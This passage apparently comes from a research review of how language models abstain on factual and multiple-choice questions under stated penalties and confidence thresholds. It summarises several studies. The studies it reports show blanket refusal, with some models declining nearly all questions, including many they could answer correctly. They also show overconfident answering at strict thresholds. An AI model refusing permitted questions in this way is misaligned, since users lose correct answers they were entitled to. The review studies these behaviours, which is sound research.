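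Parts of the prompt that don't change the stakes had larger effects. With all three I-CALM components, coverage was 56%. Leaving out the request for a confidence score lowered it to 25%, and leaving out the principles raised it to 68%. When a separate prompt told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" if uncertain and didn't mention points, coverage was 29%, and the model declined far more often than it did under a 100-point penalty.

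GPT-5 mini may also be unusual in how much the payoffs affected it. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, Zong and colleagues found that adding the principles improved the targeting of abstentions more than adding an abstention reward of 0.4 did. (The plain permission prompt, incidentally, reduced the Llama model to answering almost nothing.)

### Why some curves rise and others stay flat

Some of the disagreement between the studies is a matter of emphasis. Wu and colleagues and Mohamadi and colleagues both tested GPT-4o, on the same numbers of MedQA and GPQA questions, and describe much the same behaviour. In the earlier study, by Wu and colleagues, stating a penalty of 8 raised GPT-4o's MedQA score by 0.012 points per question. Out of 1,273 questions, that is about what it would gain by declining two that it would otherwise have answered wrongly. Its gain on GPQA corresponds to declining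 roughly 2% to 4% of the questions. Mohamadi and colleagues found no abstention on MedQA and some on GPQA.

Mohamadi and colleagues favour difficulty as the explanation for that contrast. They used the same prompt and the same "I don't know" option on both datasets, so the format can't account for it. Their models got between 24% and 74% of GPQA right, and most did considerably better on MedQA. Difficulty may be necessary for abstention to rise with the penalty, but it isn't enough, because HLE is harder still and abstention there barely moved. Perhaps the model's confidence also has to be low. Several of the models that Wang and colleagues tested reported about 85% to 90% confidence on HLE, which might explain why they didn't abstain more. But GPT-5 nano reported an average confidence of only 51% and still answered most of the questions.

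Listing abstention among the options doesn't seem to be enough to make models abstain either. Every MedQA question listed it as option E, and no model chose it. Wang and colleagues' second prompt explained exactly when to reply "ABSTAIN" and made almost no difference. A listed option could still help a model that is already inclined to abstain, but none of the four studies tested the same model on the same questions with and without the option.

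The range of penalties can't explain the flat curves, because the studies that found them used the heaviest penalties. It might help explain why Wu and colleagues saw some adjustment, because their settings change more than the size of the penalty. Moving from the lenient settings to the strict ones makes the loss for a wrong answer larger than the reward for a right one, and makes a random guess lose points on average instead of gaining them. A model could respond to that switch without computing a confidence threshold. GPT-5 mini responded to the first penalty point but not to the next 99, which would fit the same explanation.

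The type of question may matter more than whether it is multiple choice. GPT-5 mini declined about 31% of PopQA questions under a penalty of 1 or 100, and it declined 63% of SimpleQA questions in the test by Kalai and colleagues, which didn't state a penalty. Both datasets ask for isolated facts. On HLE, the same model answered at least 54% of the questions wrongly at penalties of 10 and above. A model asked for an obscure fact may retrieve nothing and so say "I don't know". Working through a problem usually produces some answer, which the model may then be inclined to submit. This explanation is speculative, and GPT-4o's rising abstention on GPQA is evidence against a strict version of it.

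The request for a confidence score may also help explain RiskEval's flat abstention curves. Both prompts that Wang and colleagues print ask for a score, and in the I-CALM experiment that request more than doubled GPT-5 mini's coverage. A model that can attach low confidence to a shaky answer may be less likely to withhold it. If so, asking for the score would reduce the abstentions RiskEval was designed to count. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mohamadi and colleagues didn't ask for confidence and still got flat curves on GSM8K and MedQA. An easy test would be to run GPT-5 mini on the same HLE questions and penalties without asking for a confidence score.

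## Experiments that state a confidence threshold

A model told only the penalty has to work out how confident it must be before answering. Stating the threshold removes that step, so if bad arithmetic caused the flat curves, abstention should rise once the prompt gives a percentage. It did rise in two such studies, with few exceptions, but the models often answered or declined at confidence levels far from the stated threshold. For example, when told to answer if its confidence was above 50%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at about 80% confidence.

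### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA to test whether models "know what they know". They grade each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Their ideal model doesn't attempt a question when it isn't confident of the answer, but they don't specify how confident it should be. Kalai and colleagues specified this by adding a scoring rule to each question, in which abstaining earns a credit equal to the confidence threshold.

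*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations* reports tests of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at confidence thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%, and also with no stated rule. Each model answered all 4,326 questions twice in each condition, and GPT-4.1 graded the replies. The OpenAI model may have been GPT-5.2, which the guide to the experiment's code lists instead of GPT-5. The guide and the paper give the same total cost, $2,778.56, so they probably describe the same runs.

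Kalai and colleagues report that abstention rose with the threshold "in all cases but one". They plot the rates, but in the text they describe only the direction of change, and they don't define a case. If a case is a step from one threshold to the next, there were 12 cases, and eight of them were steps from 50% to 75% or from 75% to 90%. Abstention would then have risen in at least seven of those eight, which is hard to explain if the models were only switching abstention on and off.

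Some of the abstention rates can be calculated from the scores. With no stated rule, Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of the questions right and scored 0.43 when each error lost one point, so it must have got about 28% wrong and declined 1%. The same calculation gives abstention rates of 7% for GPT-5, 4% for Grok 4 and 33% for Claude Opus 4.5.

For the 50% threshold, the scores give only a lower limit on the abstention rate, assuming that a model gets no more questions right at this threshold than when the prompt tells it always to guess. Grok 4 got 49% right when guessing and scored 0.22 at the 50% threshold. Under this assumption, it got at most 27% wrong at that threshold, so it declined at least 24%. The figures in the table come from this arithmetic on rounded scores, so the abstention rates could be off by about 1.5 percentage points.

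| Model | Abstention, no stated rule | Abstention at 50% threshold | Given answers that were right, no stated rule | Given answers that were right at 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | at least 4% | 72% | at least 74% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | at least 18% | 53% | at least 61% |
| Grok 4 | 4% | at least 24% | 51% | at least 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | at least 22% | 55% | at least 59% |

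Grok 4 and GPT-5 clearly abstained more when the prompt stated a 50% confidence threshold. The direction of the change was unclear for Claude Opus 4.5, since it already declined a third of the questions without the threshold. All four models scored better with the threshold, with gains ranging from 0.03 points per question for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.20 for Grok 4. The answers they still gave were also more accurate, so the questions they declined were ones they were more likely to get wrong.

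At the 75% and 90% thresholds, all four models scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. A negative score at the 75% threshold means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct. For Gemini 3 Pro, that share was already 72% with no rule and at least 74% at the 50% threshold, so raising the threshold to 75% improved it little, if at all, however many more questions the model declined.

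Kalai and colleagues plausibly attribute the negative scores to overconfidence, but a model with accurate confidence would also score below zero if it applied too low a threshold. In either case, the models had information about which answers were unreliable that they did not use. Kalai and colleagues took two independent replies to each question, asked the same model whether the replies agreed, and counted disagreement as an abstention. This raised the scores at every threshold. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55.

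The check also worked without a stated rule. At a penalty of 1, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.52 with the check and GPT-5 scored 0.28, so it helped both more than stating the threshold did. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the two methods performed about equally. The comparison slightly favors the check, which needs extra model calls, but it suggests that the models used only part of the information available to them about their own reliability.

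### What an order to guess can show

When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, its abstention rate fell by nearly 62 percentage points. The rate for o4-mini, which had hardly abstained before, fell to 0.4%. GPT-5-mini's drop is far bigger than most of the changes that penalties have produced, but it may not mean that the model adjusts finely to the stakes.

The extra answers show that GPT-5-mini had tended to decline questions it was less likely to get right. With the instruction, its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its errors by 55.9. If it mostly kept its original answers, only about 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction.

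But a crude signal would be enough to produce this result. Imagine a model whose only signal is whether it recalls a name when it reads the question. Normally it answers if it does and declines if it doesn't, but when told to guess, it answers everything. Its abstention rate would drop sharply, and the forced answers would be mostly wrong. Yet the model would decline the same questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, because its signal can't distinguish a 60% chance of being right from an 85% chance.

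A prompt that lets a model abstain when unsure but states no threshold has a related weakness, because it doesn't specify how unsure the model should be before abstaining.

A high abstention rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is cautious enough. By default, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and still gave more wrong answers than right ones, so it would score below the always-abstain baseline at a penalty of 1. Its default abstention rate also isn't very stable. In an earlier post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues reported that the same model abstained on 52% of the same test, and o4-mini on 1%.

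### Measuring confidence before the threshold appears

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how sure models were of each answer, so they could check individual decisions against confidence. Kalai and colleagues couldn't do this because they hadn't measured confidence. Kumaran's team used 1,000 SimpleQA questions and made them multiple choice by having another model invent three wrong options for each.

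In Phase 1, a model had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability it assigned to the number of its chosen option, then adjusted these probabilities to match its accuracy on another 1,000 questions. This adjustment, temperature scaling, makes the probabilities more or less extreme without changing how the options rank. The result is called calibrated confidence. Since the model couldn't abstain in this phase, the ability to abstain didn't affect the measurement.

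Phase 2 added a fifth answer option that let the model decline to answer. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had one. In Phase 3, the researchers altered the internal activity of one model. Phase 4 repeated the questions with stated confidence thresholds from 0 to 100% in steps of 10.

The main models were GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. The prompts asked for a single number with no explanation, so these results don't cover models that reason at length before answering. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions in Phase 2. That was reasonable for a study of what drives abstention, but it means the study can't show how common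 abstention is among models.

GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the SimpleQA questions when the fifth option was available. The same model never chose "I don't know" on MedQA in the tests by Mohamadi and colleagues. SimpleQA's obscure facts may explain the difference, as may the prompt's encouragement to be careful.

### Recovering the threshold a model uses

The prompt in Phase 2 gave no threshold, so Kumaran and colleagues estimated one from the decisions. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes:

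probability of abstaining = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁c + b₂d.

Here c is the calibrated confidence from Phase 1, and d is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right, which measures how easy the question is. The implicit threshold is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or decline, found by setting z to zero and solving for c.

The regression also gives a decision noise term, 1/|b₁|, which the researchers call policy temperature. A low value means the model switches abruptly from declining to answering as its confidence rises, and a high value means it switches gradually. The term covers more than randomness. GPT-4o ran with greedy decoding, so much of its apparent noise probably comes from influences on the decision that calibrated confidence doesn't capture.

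For GPT-4o, Kumaran and colleagues report an implicit threshold of about 77% and a policy temperature of 20 percentage points. Their regression with confidence as the only predictor (b₀ = 2.746, b₁ = −4.871) puts the threshold, where GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain, at 2.746/4.871, or 56%. Because adding other predictors moves the estimate by about 20 points, it is at best a rough guide to the rule GPT-4o was using.

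The evidence that confidence mattered is stronger. Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions far better than question difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text, or the wording and topic of the question. Kumaran and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in the other three models. This is some evidence against the explanation that the models decline certain topics by habit, without any estimate of their own accuracy.

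In Phase 4, the prompt told the model to rate its chance of being right from 0 to 100 without writing the number down. The model was then told to answer if it was more than T% confident, and otherwise to reply "5" to ask an oracle for advice. The task did not use points. Abstention rose with T for all four models, though Gemma needed a different prompt.

The researchers added the stated threshold to the regression. GPT-4o's even point can then be written as a threshold that depends on its confidence, with both in per cent:

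even-odds threshold = −97.6 + 1.80 × confidence.

When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline works out to about 46%. Above that threshold it was more likely to decline, although a model following the prompt would answer at every threshold below 80%. When its confidence was 60%, it was equally likely to answer or decline at a threshold of only 10%.

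Both the threshold and confidence had large effects on GPT-4o's choices. Adding confidence to a regression on the threshold alone raised its pseudo-R², a measure of fit, from 0.11 to 0.24. This is decent evidence that GPT-4o has a graded confidence estimate that affects abstention. An arbitrary ordering of the questions could also make abstention rise with the threshold, but it wouldn't make confidence such a good predictor of which questions the model declined.

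### Direction and position

GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, as it should, but it did not switch from declining to answering at about the confidence the prompt asked for. For a question on which its confidence was 80%, the fitted equation gives a 24% chance of declining at a threshold of 10%, 53% at 50%, and 80% at 90%. Under the prompt's rule, those chances should be 0%, 0% and 100%.

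The next table shows how confident each model had to be before it was as likely to answer as to decline. The figures are calculated from the published coefficients for a question of average difficulty, except that GPT-4o's row leaves out difficulty because it makes little difference for that model. The last column shows how far the stated threshold would have to rise, with confidence fixed, to take the chance of declining from 20% to 80%.

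| Model | Abstention in Phase 2 | Even point at stated 50% | Even point at stated 75% | Even point at stated 90% | Rise in threshold needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 82% | 96% | over 100% | 86 points |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 67% | 84% | 94% | 81 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 62% | 99% | over 100% | 46 points |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 36% | 60% | 74% | 109 points |

An even point over 100% means that the model would probably decline even if it were certain. Qwen's even points come closest to the stated thresholds at 75% and 90%. DeepSeek's are too low throughout, and its abstention rate changed so gradually with confidence that even a change from 0 to 100% confidence wouldn't move it between 80% and 20%.

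Kumaran and colleagues describe DeepSeek's abstention as nearly ideal. They calculate that when its confidence is 80%, it is equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of 75.7%. But their calculation leaves out the difficulty term, which amounts to assuming a question that GPT-4o got wrong in all 20 runs. With the average difficulty score of 0.65, the same coefficients give a threshold of about 96%. The nearly ideal result therefore seems to depend on assuming an unusual question.

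If a model's abstention rate rises only gradually with the threshold, the model can abstain too often at low thresholds and too rarely at high ones. At low thresholds, GPT-4o declined many questions it should have answered, and at high thresholds the answers it gave still weren't accurate enough. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that the accuracy of the answers it gave rose by only about 1.1 percentage points for each 10-point rise in the threshold. If that accuracy started between 64% and 70%, their regression would put it at roughly 74% to 79% at a 90% threshold.

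A failure to apply the threshold may not explain all of this, for two reasons. First, the researchers compared decisions with *calibrated* confidence, their best estimate of how likely the model was to be right, and the model's own estimate may have been on a different scale. Second, their prompt presented abstaining as a request to an oracle, with no stated penalty for making one. A model might therefore use the oracle whenever it was at all uncertain, to get the user a correct answer, despite the instruction to answer above T%. This could explain some of GPT-4o's caution at low thresholds, but not DeepSeek's boldness.

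Stating a threshold may also have little effect, depending on how the prompt is worded. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that. Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. Thirteen of them produced more than 80% abstention at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the one that produced 100% abstention.

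Selecting the prompt this way is defensible, because nobody can be more than 100% confident and Gemma should have declined every question at that setting. The choice also doesn't determine how the curve behaves at intermediate thresholds. Still, the rising curve shows what Gemma can do with a well-chosen prompt, and a user who wrote the original version would have seen a nearly flat curve over most of the range.

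### Two kinds of confidence, and an attempt to change one

Wang and colleagues cautioned that a model's stated confidence may not be the confidence that governs its decision. Kumaran and colleagues have some evidence on this. After Phase 1, they showed each model its own answer and asked it to choose a label from "no chance" to "almost certain". For GPT-4o, these labels barely predicted accuracy. A randomly chosen right answer would have a higher label than a randomly chosen wrong one about 55% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 75% for calibrated confidence.

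Even so, in all four models the labels and calibrated confidence each helped predict abstention beyond what the other could. Neither measure seems to capture everything that makes a model decline. This supports Wang and colleagues' caution, but it also means that verbal confidence carries some information.

In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes abstention, rather than only predicting it, by changing Gemma's internal activity. They selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly: 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. The difference between Gemma's average activity on the two groups gave them a direction, which they added to or subtracted from its activity on 500 other questions.

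Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions without the intervention, 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence, and 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the intervention's effect to a shift in confidence from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into decisions.

It is less clear that they changed Gemma's confidence in being *right*. They chose the questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so the direction might partly represent a readiness to answer. The 67% figure has a similar problem. Gemma always gave the reply with the highest probability, and the analysis measured confidence from those same probabilities. A shift in probability from "5" to the other options is nearly the same thing as the decision, so it is unsurprising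 that it accounts for most of the effect.

The accuracy of Gemma's answers is a better test, because steering that lowers real confidence should make Gemma give up its weakest answers first. Gemma favored dropping weaker answers only slightly. Between the two extremes of steering, the share of questions it answered fell from 93% to 33.5%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 53.7% to 59.2%. These figures imply that about 51% of the answers it gave up would have been correct.

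## High abstention that does not move with the threshold

Adding a line to the prompt can raise abstention at least as sharply as steering Gemma did. Moon found a line that made small open models decline about nine questions in ten, and with it their abstention rate hardly differed between stated thresholds of 50% and 90%.

### Crossing the threshold with the reply format

Moon is an independent researcher, and the study is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed. An external timestamp shows that the analysis plan existed before any grading, but the rest of the record comes only from Moon.

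The main models are 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, from four open recipes: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Tulu 3 8B from the Allen Institute for AI, and SmolLM3 3B from Hugging Face. Each recipe has three checkpoints from successive stages of training, the last of which is the released model. The 12 checkpoints are closer to four related families than to 12 independent models, and two of those families, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, share nearly the same post-training recipe.

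For the main comparison, Moon used 500 short factual questions, half from PopQA and half from the quiz collection TriviaQA. The prompt either gave no rule or gave a threshold of 50%, 75% or 90% in the wording of Kalai and colleagues. Moon tested each version with and without the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

At a threshold of 75%, this line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line (95% interval 0.4 to 1.2) and by 5.5 points without it (4.7 to 6.3). The table gives abstention rates in per cent for the released OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 models, the average of the 12 checkpoints, and five other open models that Moon added as an exploratory check.

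| Model | No line: no rule | 50% | 75% | 90% | With line: no rule | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 53 | 54 | 59 | 53 | 88 | 89 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
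| Mistral-7B | 10 | 28 | 32 | 29 | 30 | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 6 | 23 | 25 | 24 | 32 | 39 | 41 | 39 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

OLMo 3's abstention rate jumps from 12% to 80% when the prompt states a 50% threshold, then falls as the threshold gets stricter. Stating the rule barely changes Tulu 3's abstention rate until the extra line is added.

The line both names a way to abstain and restricts the form of the reply, and the design can't separate their effects. Moon's other wordings suggest that naming a way to abstain matters more. At the 75% threshold, asking the model to keep its reply to a few words cut average abstention from 20% to 9%. Abstention was 55% with a prompt that stated no threshold and told the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

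Moon also tried three rewordings of the 75% rule, all of which call for the same decisions. The two that spelled out "I don't know" as the reply produced abstention rates of 24% and 35%, while the third, which said only to abstain, produced 10%.

The flat curves are a little surprising because the threshold in this wording is also the reward for abstaining, and Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded strongly to such a reward. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns. Zong and colleagues' results for smaller rewards fit this fairly well. With a penalty of 1 and no reward for abstaining, GPT-5 mini answered 85% of the PopQA questions. It answered 69% with a reward of 0.2 and 65% with a reward of 0.8.

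Those rewards correspond to confidence thresholds of 50%, 60% and 90%, so coverage changed by 16 points between the 50% and 60% thresholds and by 4 points between 60% and 90%. When the prompt also included I-CALM's principles, coverage was 58.9% at a reward of 0.2 and 60.5% at 0.8. The size of the reward must have some effect, though, since a reward of 40 points had cut coverage to 43%.

### Is the curve flat because it has nowhere to go?

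With the extra line and a 50% threshold, the 12 checkpoints already declined 93% of the questions, so abstention could rise by at most seven points. A flat curve at such a high abstention rate is weak evidence that the threshold doesn't affect the checkpoints' abstention.

Mistral-7B, Phi-4, Granite and Qwen3-14B are more informative because their abstention rates with the line stayed between 38% and 66%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their rates by −0.4, +2.6, −0.4 and +3.4 points respectively, although each had room to rise by at least 37 points. A ceiling can't explain these small changes, or the results without the line, where abstention across the 12 checkpoints started at 24% and fell.

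A flat curve could still be correct if the models' answers were very accurate, as in the earlier example of five easy and five obscure questions. Moon's scores and abstention rates imply that, at the 75% threshold, Mistral and Granite got about 75% of their answers right, Phi-4 about 78%, and Qwen3-14B about 83%. If they answered mostly the same questions at the 90% threshold, as the nearly identical abstention rates suggest, many of those answers fell short of the stricter threshold.

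The models' stated confidence doesn't explain why they abstain so often at every threshold. When Moon made them answer every question and then asked how likely each answer was to be right, they gave 90% or more on 87% to 97% of the questions. A model acting on that confidence would have declined very few. Some unstated confidence could explain the pattern, but it would have to be above 90% on nearly all the questions a model answers and below 50% on the rest. It would also have to greatly overstate the model's accuracy on the questions it answers. It seems simpler to suppose that the number in the prompt has little effect on these models.

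Qwen2.5-7B is the best candidate for an exception. Its abstention rate rose by about 6 percentage points without the line and by 4.8 points with it. The second increase is a net change of 24 decisions out of 500, which may well be real but is small for such a large change in the stakes.

Moon also gave the four released models 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, without the extra line. When the threshold rose from 75% to 90%, abstention went from 88% to 86% for OLMo 3, 11% to 12% for OLMo 2, 24% to 22% for Tulu 3, and 18% to 20% for SmolLM3. No model abstained detectably more at 90%, and Tulu 3 abstained detectably less.

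Apart from OLMo 3, these models had plenty of room to abstain more, and their low accuracy was a strong reason to do so, since all four got only 6% to 11% of the questions right without a rule. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, though on the full SimpleQA and with a different grader, so the flat abstention rates of these small models shouldn't be generalized to all language models.

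OLMo 3 abstained 88% of the time, but all 24 answers it gave at the 75% threshold were wrong, so this result provides no evidence of skill in choosing which questions to answer. It isn't strong evidence that the model chose badly either. If each answer had a 6% chance of being right, 24 answers picked at random would all be wrong about 23% of the time.

### Telling blanket refusal from caution

Blanket refusal means abstaining on nearly every question, including many the model would get right. Comparing the model's score with the score for always abstaining helps identify it, particularly at a lenient threshold, where a model has the most to gain by answering. Low coverage alone isn't enough, because a model that knows almost nothing should decline almost everything. High accuracy on the answered questions isn't enough either, because a model can achieve it by answering only a few easy ones.

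Moon's results allow such a check. Moon showed each checkpoint its own forced answer in a fresh chat, asked whether the answer was correct, and recorded the probability the checkpoint gave to "True". Moon then adjusted these probabilities to match observed accuracy and kept only the answers whose probability exceeded the threshold. The next table compares this external rule with the models' own decisions under the "I abstain" line. Gains are points per question above always abstaining, on the scale where abstaining scores the threshold value.

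| Threshold | Coverage, own decisions | Accuracy of answers | Gain | Coverage, external rule | Accuracy of answers | Gain | Gain with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | +0.025 | 46% | 71% | +0.092 | +0.237 |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | +0.008 | 17% | 82% | +0.012 | +0.119 |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | −0.005 | 4% | 89% | +0.001 | +0.047 |

At a 50% threshold, any answer with better than even odds of being correct is worth giving, but the models withheld most of those answers. Their 82% accuracy therefore makes them look more successful than they were. They got about a tenth of the available gain, while the external rule answered six times as many questions and got about two fifths of it. At a 90% threshold, there is so little to gain that both policies are within 0.01 of the baseline.

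The comparison somewhat favors the external rule, because Moon adjusted the probabilities using labels from the same test set, holding out a part at a time. When Moon fitted the adjustment on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the external rule did worse than the "I abstain" line at a 75% threshold. So the checkpoints have information that can be used to make abstention change with the threshold, but a user would need suitable labelled questions to use it.

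Under this prompt, each checkpoint answered only about 40 of the 500 questions on average. Its forced answers to those questions were right about 85% of the time, against 47% over all questions. Choosing the same number of questions by the probability of "True" gave no clear improvement. The checkpoints therefore seem to separate strong answers from weak ones, but their cut-off is very strict and stays roughly the same whatever the stated threshold.

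That strictness can lower a model's score. Without the line, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model declined 36% of the questions at the 75% threshold, got about 88% of its answers right, and scored +0.33 points per question on the penalty scale. With the line, it declined 98% and scored about +0.01.

Models that abstain more also don't necessarily score higher. On the full set of 1,000 questions without the line, an early OLMo 3 checkpoint declined 48% and scored −0.79 at a penalty of 3, while a Tulu 3 checkpoint declined 6% and scored −0.42. The scores imply that about 37% of the OLMo checkpoint's answers were right, compared with 64% for Tulu.

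### When refusing nearly everything is consistent

A flat curve near 100% can still be reasonable, since under the rule a model that is less than 50% sure of almost every answer should decline almost every question. With the line and a 50% threshold, the released OLMo 3 model declined 483 of the 500 questions, and when forced to answer those 483, it got only 32% right. If it couldn't tell which ones it would get right, declining all of them was the right decision, even though it gave up about 155 correct answers.

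Moon's results without the line are hard to reconcile with the defence. At the same 50% threshold, Tulu 3 declined 82% of the questions with the line and 8% without it, and the same confidences cannot justify both rates. Even without the line, the rule told Tulu 3 to abstain. So if the model was unsure all along and the line only let it act on this, it must have missed an instruction it would otherwise have followed. OLMo 3 fits the defence better, since it declined 80% without the line, but it too stated at least 90% confidence in most of its forced answers.

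### Permission to say "I don't know"

Zong and colleagues found even more extreme refusal when they gave Meta's Llama-3-8B a plain prompt that told it to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know, followed by its best guess. The model answered 0.2% of PopQA's 14,267 questions, or roughly 30, and none of the questions in SimpleQA Verified. When the prompt didn't mention abstaining, it answered more than 96% of the questions in each dataset.

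On PopQA, about 12% of the answers Llama still gave were wrong, the lowest error rate of any method Zong and colleagues tried on this model. To avoid rewarding a model for lowering its error rate by declining almost everything, they add the share of would-be errors it declines to the share of would-be correct answers it gives, then subtract 1. A model scores 1 if it declines all the questions it would get wrong and no others, and 0 if its abstention is unrelated to correctness. Llama scored 0.006 because it declined nearly all its would-be errors but also more than 99% of its would-be correct answers.

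The full I-CALM prompt contains the same permission, but under that prompt Llama answered 45% of PopQA and its targeting score rose to 0.490. The permission therefore can't have caused the collapse by itself. The rest of the prompt must matter a great deal, even though it contains no facts that would help the model answer the questions.

The collapse may not have been worse in terms of points, however. The I-CALM prompt offers 0.4 points for abstaining, so declining every question earns an average of 0.4. Llama's answers under that prompt were wrong 51.5% of the time, for an average of about 0.21. On SimpleQA Verified, where 91% of its answers were wrong, the average was about −0.18. I-CALM made Llama much better at choosing which questions to decline, but Llama still answered far too many given the points the prompt offered.

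### Adding an option, and removing the right one

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether offering an extra option is enough to make models abstain. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 1,000 logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false given some statements. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

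Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. In one reply, the model wrote that it would go with "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. On four-option tests, though, the models rarely chose the extra option. They chose it on at most 2.5% of MedQA questions, much as Mohamadi and colleagues had found with "I don't know" on the same test.

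When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option again, the models got about 66% of the declined logic problems right. The researchers conclude that the models could answer these problems but denied it, which seems too strong. Guessing gets half of true/false problems right, so a model would score 66% if it could solve about a third of them and guessed the rest. At a 75% threshold, declining them all would be the right choice on average. The prompt didn't state a threshold, so we can't tell how many abstentions were too many.

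"Unknown" is also the correct label for other problems in both logic datasets, where the statements neither prove nor refute the conclusion. A model that fails to find a proof might therefore choose "Unknown" as its answer, not as a way to abstain. This would explain why the models' stated reason for 94.6% to 100% of these abstentions was that the problem was unanswerable, and perhaps why the effect is so small on medical questions. The experiment is good evidence that offering a third choice changes replies, but weaker evidence about how models abstain when they lack knowledge of a fact.

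Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the correct answer from 1,118 ten-option maths questions and let models either choose one of the remaining nine options or reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt set the score at 4 points for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and −0.5, −1 or −2 for a wrong choice. To exclude questions a model couldn't solve anyway, they looked at those it had answered correctly in every run of the original test.

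The size of the penalty made almost no difference to how often models chose a wrong option. GPT-5-mini did so on 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of these questions as the penalty rose, and none of the six models changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. Telling the models to abstain when no listed option was valid had a much larger effect. At a penalty of 1, it cut wrong choices from 31.2% to 9.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 75.7% to 45.5% for GPT-4.1-nano, compared with a prompt that stated only the scoring. A more general instruction about uncertainty had mixed effects, and made GPT-4.1-mini choose wrong options more often.

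These results fit the pattern of wording mattering more than stakes, but the task's design partly explains why abstention stays flat as the penalty rises. The three penalties correspond to confidence thresholds of 11%, 20% and 33%. A model should abstain at all three if it detects that the right answer is missing, and answer at all three if it is fairly confident in a remaining option. Only a model whose confidence is between 11% and 33% should switch from answering to abstaining as the penalty rises.

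Unlike a penalty, the helpful instruction also gives a model information about the question, because it states that all the options might be wrong. Abstaining is always correct once the right option is removed, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score on this part of the test. Kim and Jung show that models often fail to reject a bad set of options, but their design provides much less evidence about whether the same models can weigh risks.

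### Hedges that count as abstentions

All these rates depend on what counts as an abstention, which is hard to decide when a model writes freely. Moon used a language model as the main grader, which marked a reply as an abstention if its content wasn't an attempt to answer. Moon checked this with a simple program that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" or "abstain" in the first sentence.

At the 75% threshold without the extra line, on 1,000 questions, the grader counted an average of about 20% of replies as abstentions across the 12 checkpoints, and the program counted about 14%. They disagreed much more on some models. The grader counted 10% for the released SmolLM3 model and 5% for Tulu 3, while the program counted 0.1% and 0.2%. Almost none of the replies that the grader counted as abstentions for these two models opened by declining to answer. For one OLMo 3 model trained with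 reinforcement learning, on a smaller set of questions, the grader counted 20% and the program 1%.

About a quarter of OLMo 3's undeclared abstentions were unfinished replies, cut off at the length limit of 256 tokens (the word fragments that models generate).

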